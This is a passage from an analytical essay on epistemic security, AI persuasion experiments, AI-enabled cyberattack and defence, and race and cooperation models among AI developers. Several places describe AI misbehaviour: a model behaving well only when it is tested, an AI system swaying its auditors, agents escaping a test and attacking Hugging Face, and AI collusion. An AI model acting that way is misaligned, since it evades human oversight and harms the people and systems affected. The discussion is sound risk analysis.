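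Technology has made good information easier to produce and spread, but International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* points out that people also have to respond to the information they receive. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, Seger (2023) argues that the subject deserves priority among global catastrophic risks even if societies aren't reasoning any worse than before, because the level of epistemic security they need to manage their risks is rising. A country could get better at handling information and still fall behind. AI fits this argument because it may produce emergencies that are fast and hard to understand. But the argument doesn't show how far any country is below the level it needs, or how far research could close the gap.

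### From a warning to a decision

Suppose there are signs in a new AI model's test results that it behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested. Better reasoning can reduce the risk only if somebody notices the signs and someone with authority believes them. The companies and government departments involved then have to agree on a response and carry it out before thousands of businesses depend on the model.

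Testers may miss the signs because they have too much else to read. Seger and colleagues observe that abundant information spreads attention thin, so essential facts don't always reach the people who need them. AI could make this worse. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that people who hand their thinking over to AI may lose some of their own ability to think, and that feedback loops between people and AI systems can narrow the range of ideas both draw on. Analysts who all consult the same model may overlook the same thing.

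A minister who hears about the signs may reasonably doubt them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment written for policymakers, describes the evidence on AI risks as uneven: harms from AI-generated media are now well supported by empirical evidence, while the case for risks from future abilities relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A minister who requires the same standard of proof for both will act on fake videos long before she acts on a model that might deceive its testers.

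Agreement can fail even when many people believe the warning. In a polarised country, one party may dismiss it because the other party raised it first. Even a government that agrees may lack the legal power to stop a release, or may need six months to use that power.

Fixing one of these problems can aggravate another, so Seger and colleagues caution against treating epistemic threats as a list with a narrow fix for each. For example, a campaign that teaches people to be suspicious of alarming claims might protect them from hoaxes but also make them ignore the testers.

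### Leaders who understand the danger

The managers at Bhopal knew the tank was supposed to be refrigerated, so better information would have helped them little. The same may be true of people who run AI companies.

Suppose the head of a company thinks that releasing her new model carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If she holds back, she expects a less careful rival to take the lead, which she thinks carries a 12% chance. Better research then shows that both figures should be twice as high. She is more frightened, but 20% is still lower than 24%, so she releases the model. An accurate estimate changes her decision only if it changes which option looks better, and in a race it may not. She would need an agreement with her rival to make holding back the safer choice.

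A leader may also gain from a risk that falls mostly on other people. Someone who stands to make a fortune might knowingly accept a 1% chance of disaster that the public would reject. Better reasoning can still help in this case by informing voters, courts and regulators, who can make the risky choice less attractive to the leader. The argument for epistemic security is therefore strongest where leaders are mistaken or outsiders have some power over them, and weak where a few well-informed people can ignore everyone else.

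### Using machine learning to advise leaders

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed using machine learning to improve the judgement of political leaders. They imagined systems that forecast world events better than any person, suggest considerations a leader has missed, and point out inconsistencies in the leader's thinking. Such systems would be most useful when leaders have little time and emotions are high. They gave the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an example, because humanity has come closest to global catastrophe in such situations.

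The example shows why leaders' judgement matters, but also a limit of the proposal. American officials didn't know in 1962 that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons. A system that reasoned perfectly from American intelligence reports would have lacked this fact too. It might still have helped officials consider what the reports could be missing, or how dangerous an invasion would be if the reports were wrong.

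Hendrycks suggested a more specific connection to AI in a companion essay. A company may rush out a model because it wrongly believes its rivals are further ahead, and better forecasts would correct the mistake. This is a good case for forecasting because the company's leaders already want to be right about their rivals, so a forecast can change what they do without their becoming more cautious or public-spirited.

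The proposal was explicitly tentative. It warned of *capabilities externalities*, in which safety research also makes AI systems more capable in general, and said the area would be less promising if these proved hard to avoid. Prediction is a large part of intelligence, so a better forecaster might also be a better planner. Hendrycks replied that forecasting skill isn't strongly related to IQ in people, and that much of the work is engineering around existing models. This reply is reasonable for a tool that finds relevant news and presents it to a model, but less so for research that trains models to reason better about the future. If ordinary progress would produce good forecasters anyway, externalities are less of a concern, but safety researchers also deserve less credit for the forecasts.

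Hendrycks judged in 2022 that forecasting was fairly far outside what models could do. Models have improved so much since then that this judgement is out of date. But accuracy on everyday questions wouldn't show that a system can warn of a disaster. Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose a kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year. These are the expected scores of a system that correctly says 1% every year and of one that always says the disaster is impossible:

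Correct system: 0.01 × (1 − 0.01)² + 0.99 × (0 − 0.01)² = 0.0099

Blind system: 0.01 × (1 − 0)² + 0.99 × (0 − 0)² = 0.0100

Under some scoring rules, two forecasting systems can score almost the same on rare disasters even if one of them would never give a warning. Other rules penalize a confident mistake far more heavily, but only after the disaster happens. Hendrycks noted that a forecasting benchmark would need decades of historical data to test predictions of rare events. He also cited Nassim Taleb's argument that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security. A leader who has seen a system get hundreds of election and inflation questions right may trust it too much when it forecasts a low probability of war.

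### Correcting false beliefs through conversation

The best experimental evidence that AI can improve people's beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. Psychologists had long found that corrections have modest effects, often smaller or absent among committed believers. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported much larger effects. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it, then discussed it with an AI model that tried to talk them out of it.

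*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment, changing one feature at a time to find out why it worked. The first study had 1,290 American participants. An AI model turned each person's theory into a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the standard version, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6. The table compares this fall with the results of five variations.

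| How the conversation went | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version: the AI argued with evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI aimed to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

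Only removing evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The study could detect only differences of about six or seven points or more between versions, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little. In a second study with 903 people and a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs. A single tailored message, with no conversation, reduced belief by 11.8 points.

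These results count against the idea that people believed the AI only because it seemed neutral or friendly. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still about 11 points among those with fairly low trust. The results are encouraging for epistemic security because they suggest that many people respond to relevant evidence even on subjects where they seem immovable. A person who knew the details of every theory might do as well as the AI, if one were available.

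These results call for caution because the same team ran the original experiments and the replication, and the participants had all agreed to take an online survey. Most also kept their belief, though in a weaker form. Among participants who began above the midpoint of the scale, 17% ended below it in the first study and 23% in the second.

### The same models can mislead

An AI model that can give people evidence against a false belief could presumably also invent evidence for one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI model to argue for or against it. The table shows how much belief changed in three of the experiments.

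| Model and instructions | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When they weren't instructed to be accurate, the models were about equally good at misleading people and at correcting them. The standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the one without safeguards. In the first experiment, participants also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. However, arguing against a theory produced large changes in belief more often, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguing in favour.

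Participants in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* discussed subjects they had wondered about alone, with nobody arguing the other side. In politics, an AI model would compete with skilled human campaigners. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters who chose the issues, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

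| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity.

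The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

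*Just the Facts* complicates this explanation. Its short version cut the number of claims by about a third without apparently weakening the effect. Perhaps a few relevant facts are enough when someone has already explained why they hold a belief, while an argument about public policy leaves more room for adding points. The limits on the AI also changed its speed, length and number of claims together, so they don't show which matters most.

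When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but many people talk to AI models every day. A short-lived effect can also cause harm if someone makes an important decision soon after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with bad goals could sway its auditors, and it might need to do so only once.

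### What might separate informing from manipulating

Every AI model in the conspiracy experiments was given a conclusion to argue for. Arguing against a theory usually moved people towards the truth because about nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-checker. During an AI emergency, nobody could know in advance which side to assign. A system that informs people should move them closer to the truth even when its designers don't know it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conditions of such an emergency by studying theories about events that are still developing.

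Requiring accuracy is the most promising design change so far. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and barely affected its ability to correct them. When the model promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%. It still increased belief in the theories by 4.6 points, probably in part because true facts can mislead when they are selected to support one side. A better system might also have to present the strongest evidence against its own conclusion.

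An instruction to a model protects people only if the operator includes it, and someone running a disinformation campaign would leave it out. A developer can make misuse harder by training the model to refuse, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. Refusal training doesn't stop someone who can remove a model's safeguards or build their own model. It also gives the developer a lot of influence over public debate, because the developer decides which positions the model won't argue for.

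Some obvious protections against AI manipulation look weak. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no clear difference in *Just the Facts*, so a warning label may do little. Limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies removed its advantage over people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but a developer has little commercial reason to slow down a popular product.

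After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, correcting people left them believing the theory less than they had at the start. Researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. A real manipulator wouldn't admit the deception or arrange the correction, so someone else would have to detect the falsehoods and reach the same audience. AI fact-checkers could help with detection. The researchers used one to grade more than 95,000 statements, far more than a team of people could check during a crisis.

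### From better beliefs to safer decisions

The experiments give good support to the claim that accessible, relevant evidence can change what individuals believe, which is one of the steps between warnings and action. They don't show that it changes the beliefs of officials, who have advisers, reputations and career interests. The idea that AI would help people notice warning signs rests mostly on argument and the hope of better forecasts. There is a little evidence about how beliefs spread from the fourth experiment of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, in which participants wrote mock social media posts. Talking to an AI that argued against a theory greatly improved the posts, while talking to one that argued for it had little effect. But the experiment doesn't show that more accurate posts would help a government and a company reach an agreement.

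None of these experiments measured an institution's decision, and how much better individual beliefs improve a decision can depend heavily on who has the authority to stop. Suppose all five members of a company's board wrongly believe that a dangerous model is safe. Each talks separately to an AI system that presents the evidence, and each has a 23% chance of switching sides, the rate in the second study of *Just the Facts*. If stopping the release takes a majority, the chance that at least three members change their minds is about 8%. If any one member can stop it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.77⁵, or about 73%. Discussion among the members could raise or lower either figure.

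Researchers could test more of the chain by running crisis exercises with experienced officials. They could randomly assign AI advisers to some teams, hide a real warning among several false ones, and record whether each team acted in time and how often it stopped something harmless. Some teams should get an adviser with a hidden aim, to see whether anyone notices. The exercises would have to include competition, such as a rival who gains from every delay, because well-informed leaders are most likely to go ahead despite a warning when they face competition.

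## Defending computer systems against AI-enabled attack

A government that decides to shut down a dangerous AI model can do so only if nobody has already copied it onto computers elsewhere. The value of good judgement in a crisis therefore depends partly on computer security, which supporters of indirect work also count as a diffuse factor. Security is in one respect easier to study than safety culture or collective reasoning, because testers can attack a practice network repeatedly and count how often they get in. It is harder to show how much a more secure network reduces existential risk.

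### Four routes from security to survival

Hendrycks and Mazeika give three reasons for using machine learning in cyberdefence. Developers may keep very capable models on private computers, and a thief who copied one could spread it widely. Attackers could also take control of a well-behaved AI system and use it to cause harm. Finally, attacks on infrastructure such as power grids could lead to conflict between great powers. A further argument is that well-defended computers would limit a *misaligned* AI system (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend). Its main premise comes from a companion essay by Hendrycks, who called cyberattacks one of the fastest ways for a superintelligent system to influence the world.

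The argument about theft involves few steps. A thief has to obtain the model, run it, get past its safeguards and use it for something catastrophic, and good security prevents the first step. The argument's main weakness is that someone else may soon release an equally capable model. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models anyone could download trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability, and the gap has since narrowed. Preventing a theft may therefore delay the thief's access to a comparable model by months rather than years, though AISI cautions that downloadable models may not match the latest advances as quickly.

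An AI system's good behaviour is little protection once an attacker hijacks it. The harm depends on what the system is allowed to do, so hijacking a customer service chatbot would do far less damage than hijacking an AI system that runs a power station. The danger is greater if thousands of organisations use the same product, because one flaw could expose all of them.

The argument about war is the weakest. Its first steps are plausible. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states. But scholars disagree about whether easier attacks make war more likely. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain that states may feel more threatened when attacking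 is easy, and so have more reason to strike first. They also cite Erik Gartzke's argument that an advantage for attackers in cyberspace can help defenders in physical conflicts. Even if great-power war contributes as much to existential risk as Ord guessed, better cyberdefence might do little to reduce that contribution.

The argument about misaligned AI gained support in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Better security might have contained them or at least alerted staff sooner. But a company may give an AI agent passwords and broad access for its work, and an agent with access doesn't need to break in. In that case, restricting what each agent can do would help more than stronger defences against outsiders.

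A relatively small number of computers store the most capable models or give AI agents significant powers, and the risks of theft, hijacking and misaligned AI make these computers especially important to protect. Better security in general is also useful, because AI companies use much of the same software as everyone else, and an escaped model could do more damage if other networks were easy to enter. Hendrycks lists the criticism that protecting particular models may be necessary but general improvements aren't useful, which is therefore too strong. Still, a given amount of effort probably reduces existential risk more at a leading AI company than at a typical business.

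### What different defences change

Defenders can act on different parts of the risk equation:

| Defence | How it works | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and patching flaws | Engineers look for mistakes in software and correct them | Reduces vulnerability |
| Memory-safe code | Programmers use languages that prevent common mistakes in handling a computer's memory | Reduces vulnerability |
| Formal verification | Engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a precise specification | Reduces vulnerability |
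| Restricted permissions | Each person or program gets only the access it needs | Reduces exposure |
| Recovery planning | Staff keep tested backups and practise restoring services | Reduces vulnerability by limiting the damage |

Any of these can also reduce the hazard if it makes attacks expensive enough to deter some attackers. But each has gaps. A mathematical proof covers only what is in the specification, so engineers can prove that a program follows its access rules even if those rules are too generous. Memory-safe code doesn't help if an administrator chooses a weak password. Backups can restore a power company's records, which might keep an attack from growing into an international crisis, but they can't undo the theft of an AI model.

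### A ten-step attack

Suppose an attacker has to complete ten steps to steal a model, and has a 90% chance of succeeding at each one regardless of how the others went. The chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If better defences reduce the chance at each step to 80%, the overall chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Modest improvements throughout the network would therefore prevent more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

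However, the attacker can try again. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 68%

Repeated attempts more than cancel the benefit of the better defences, unless somebody notices the failures. The last column of this table assumes that each failure has a 50% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out permanently.

| Success at each step | One attempt | Up to ten attempts, with no detection | Up to ten attempts, with 50% detection after each failure |
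|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 99% | 52% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% | 19% |

Detection and stronger defences reinforce each other. Attackers fail more often against a stronger network, and each failure gives defenders another chance to notice them.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A real attacker may find a shortcut that avoids several steps, or learn enough from one failure to do better next time. Repeated attempts may also help less than calculated. If the attack usually fails because most networks have no usable flaw at one of the steps, trying the same network again won't help. In the extreme case, all ten attempts on a network have the same result, and the chance that any of them succeeds remains 11%.

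### When better tools help attackers

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more, which is similar to what happens when both get better AI tools. One of their models concerns *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about but the developers and users don't.

Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defenders independently find *D*. The attacker can expect to have this many zero days:

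*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the defenders miss 90% of the attacker's discoveries, so the attacker has nine zero days. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each side finds 90, the attacker has only nine again, because the defenders miss just 10% of the attacker's discoveries. More investment therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. The same is true in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, where a small defending army leaves gaps for the attacker but a large enough one can cover the whole front.

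The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders fix every flaw they find. The second assumption matters because organisations often install patches late. The last column of this table shows the case where defenders fix only half of the flaws they find before the attacker can use them.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws the attacker can use if defenders fix everything they find | Flaws the attacker can use if defenders fix half in time |
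|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If defenders patch slowly, improvements in finding software flaws keep helping attackers and never reach the point where they start to help defenders. A country that pays for AI tools to find flaws but not for staff to fix them could become less secure.

Other changes favour defenders. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, so defenders will fix more of the flaws that attackers know about. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automation was unclear. They expected defenders to gain the advantage if their tools could eventually find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

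*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that defenders benefit from the later part of this pattern only if companies invest in defence. A bank may do so while a small hospital doesn't, so the balance can differ between them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that "offense-defense balance" has several meanings, including the extent of damage and the incentive to attack. It argues that looking for ways to help defence is probably more useful than deciding which side is ahead. That seems right for choosing research, though a funder still needs to know whether a particular tool would help attackers more than defenders.

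### What AI models can already do

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the Anthropic model had completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company's network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take people about 20 hours. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If all the steps were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate at each step from about 96% to about 98% would be enough to double the success rate on the whole attack from 30% to 60%.

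AISI also tracks the longest tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long each task would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and the two strongest models it tested that spring exceeded both trends. The estimates are uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

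The Last Ones had no active defenders, so AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with help from the NCSC and a security company. Zero Energy simulates a research company with stronger protections and no deliberate way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had.

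| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Ten attempts at the newest model's median cost would total less than $2,000. Many criminals could afford that, so repeated attempts are a realistic threat if they can get a similar model without safeguards.

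The test was easier than attacking a well-defended company in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI disabled the models' safeguards, and that the network had automated protection but no person or AI system responding to incidents. A standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud identity services or real users.

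Some of these limitations mean that the test may understate the risk. AISI thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' performance. The NCSC's Peter Haigh suggests that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The simulation's lack of a security team is probably the most important limitation, because detection makes repeated attempts risky for an attacker.

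AI-assisted attacks have also begun outside the laboratory. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget links an AI-powered attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to an outage of online services that lasted days. These incidents are serious but far from an existential catastrophe.

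### What AI can do for defenders

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, held in August 2025 by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built automated systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. These results show that AI can help repair flaws as well as find them, but the contest didn't test how quickly thousands of organisations would install the patches.

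AISI also used AI models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform, and over two weeks its staff found and fixed several real problems. The test was small but useful, because AISI could make the repairs itself. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes other uses, such as investigating threats and automating responses to them. Fast automated responses could greatly raise the detection rate in the ten-step example if attackers can't easily trigger false alarms.

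An AI company can give defenders a head start by restricting who may use a new model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it. But by 30 April, 23 days later, OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 generally available, and Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found it comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws. OpenAI has since kept some of GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities out of the public version and plans to offer defenders looser restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

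Restricted access is a reasonable precaution, but such a short head start helps only organisations that can find and fix the flaws in their systems in that time. It could also widen the gap between large companies with security teams and smaller ones without them. A water company may benefit if its software supplier gets early access, but it still has to install the supplier's patches.

### Slow repairs and old weaknesses

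Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, which many will struggle to do. A hospital has to check that an update won't disable medical equipment, and may have to wait until staff can safely take a system out of use. Meanwhile, the published update can alert attackers to the flaw. The time between finding a flaw and installing its repair is therefore as important a measure of defence as the number of flaws found.

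Some equipment can't be patched. Energy companies still use control systems that their designers never meant to connect to the internet. Haigh recommends taking such systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them. This reduces exposure without repairing anything, but it may be expensive if engineers rely on remote access to keep the power on.

Patching also doesn't fix many of the weaknesses that attackers use. Since September 2026, the NCSC has recorded several incidents involving autonomous tools that look for simple weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were exploiting the results of years of neglected maintenance rather than new memory flaws or known flaws that organisations had failed to patch. Stronger passwords and fewer systems open to the internet might have prevented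 such attacks, and neither requires new research. Memory-safe code and a better search for unknown flaws would not have prevented them.

This weakens the case for cyberdefence research, though not for better security. The NCSC does not regard its advice as new, but says organisations now need to act on it more urgently. A researcher might therefore do more good by making ordinary precautions cheap and automatic than by inventing a more sophisticated defence that only the best-run companies adopt.

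### Objections to relying on cyberdefence

Research meant for defenders can also help attackers. The tools in the recent incidents included free programs for *penetration testing*, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipated this problem and wanted research to focus on clearly defensive tools, such as threat detectors. But this restriction can hinder defenders, who often need to find a weakness before they can fix it, as AISI did on its own platform.

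Openness may still favour defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code usually helps defence, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers can correct them. His argument doesn't apply to equipment that nobody can patch, and it is less convincing for biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable AI model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

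People are another weakness. ITPro, citing the NCSC's annual review, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, which included phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) and the misuse of valid accounts. Deception could become more effective with AI models that persuade people better than professional canvassers. A formally verified program can't stop an employee from approving a fraudulent request that looks genuine, but restricting employees' permissions limits what an attacker gains by deceiving one of them.

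Some routes to catastrophe don't require breaking into a computer system. A person could misuse an AI model that anyone can download, or a government could give an AI system control of its weapons. People might also lose influence gradually as companies and governments come to need them less, even if every computer were secure.

The most fundamental objection is that an AI system might become far better at attacking than anyone is at defending. Zero Energy is a small warning of this, because experts designed the test to be difficult and were wrong about how long it would last. They could see that it had failed and build a harder one, but people might not get a second chance with a system that could copy itself beyond their control. They could use equally capable AI systems for defense, but those systems would need extensive access, so it would be critical that they were trustworthy.

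### Why delay can still be worthwhile

Supporters reply that a defence can be valuable even if a strong attacker could eventually overcome it. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that armed forces also face powerful adversaries and often try to make attacks require more resources because they can't make them impossible.

Delay also gives defenders time to notice an attack. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder, and can stop the attack once it does. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack lasted 15.4 hours, and an attack that long would go unnoticed about 45% of the time. If stronger defences made it last 42.6 hours, the older model's median, it would go unnoticed only about 11% of the time. The extra time would make no difference on a network that nobody monitors.

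The calculation assumes the attacker is no better at hiding than before. A much more capable AI system might avoid detection for weeks, or act so quickly that an alert comes too late. Supporters' reply is therefore strongest for attacks by people and by AI systems not much more capable than those of 2026. It also applies best to the leading AI companies, which can afford to monitor their networks constantly and can stop running a model as soon as they suspect someone is stealing or misusing it.

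## Cooperation and competitive pressure

Constant monitoring takes time and money, so competitive pressure can discourage it, as it can other expensive precautions. Cooperation could ease that pressure, but Hendrycks and Mazeika rated cooperative AI the hardest of the systemic problems to make progress on.

### Where cooperation can fail

AI systems, the companies that develop them and the states that govern those companies can all fail to cooperate. Suppose two countries use AI agents to defend their military networks. Both agents work as their designers intended, but each treats the other's scans as preparation for an attack and responds more aggressively. The exchange becomes a crisis before any official has read the logs.

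Companies fail to cooperate when one shortens its safety tests because a competitor is about to release a model, and the competitor then does the same. States fail to cooperate when each refuses to restrict its own companies for fear that the other won't, or when one mistakes another's AI accident for a deliberate attack. Rivalry between states can also worsen rivalry between companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September 2026 President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

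### Promises that others can check

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research on how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. They divide the necessary abilities into understanding other parties, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and laws. They want researchers to study situations where interests partly conflict as well as those where they align, because trust and deception matter only when interests conflict.

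In one of their examples, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind her. She would gladly let the other drivers pass if she knew none of them would take the space. But they can't make a promise she has reason to believe, so everyone waits.

AI companies face a similar problem if they agree to delay their next large training runs. Each has reason to worry that another has secretly started. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware and cryptography may help with commitment problems. In one possible design, the chips in each data centre would record how much computation every job uses and sign the record with a key that the company can't copy. An inspector could then confirm that no job had exceeded the agreed size without learning how the model works. The records would cover only chips that the inspector knew about, and a company might split a large run into smaller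 ones, but cheating would become harder and more expensive.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and others, updates this research programme with more attention to what can go wrong. It lists three main ways a group of AI systems can fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors, including unequal information, selection pressures, and problems of commitment and trust. Collusion is a misuse of cooperative skill, which the 2020 paper had discussed mainly as a possible downside of the research.

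### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

Score = *c* − *s*

The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A rival's success is therefore as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1, and the team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is large, ability affects the outcome more than cutting corners does. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could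 do better by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But in the half of cases where it would have won without the cut, it runs a 1% risk of disaster, which cancels out the gain. Neither team gains by reducing its safety, so both stay completely safe.

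Now suppose both capabilities are public and one team leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake it by choosing just under 0.2. The rival would accept the resulting disaster risk of over 80%, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this by cutting its safety level to 0.3, since the rival could then win only by making disaster certain. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

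If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. The strongest team always wins, so the danger is greatest when even the strongest team is weak. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*μ*) | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
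| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in the model, but public information (knowing about rivals too) is sometimes safer than private information (knowing only about oneself). This happens in the bottom row, where cutting corners brings a large advantage and enmity is moderate.

### What the result depends on

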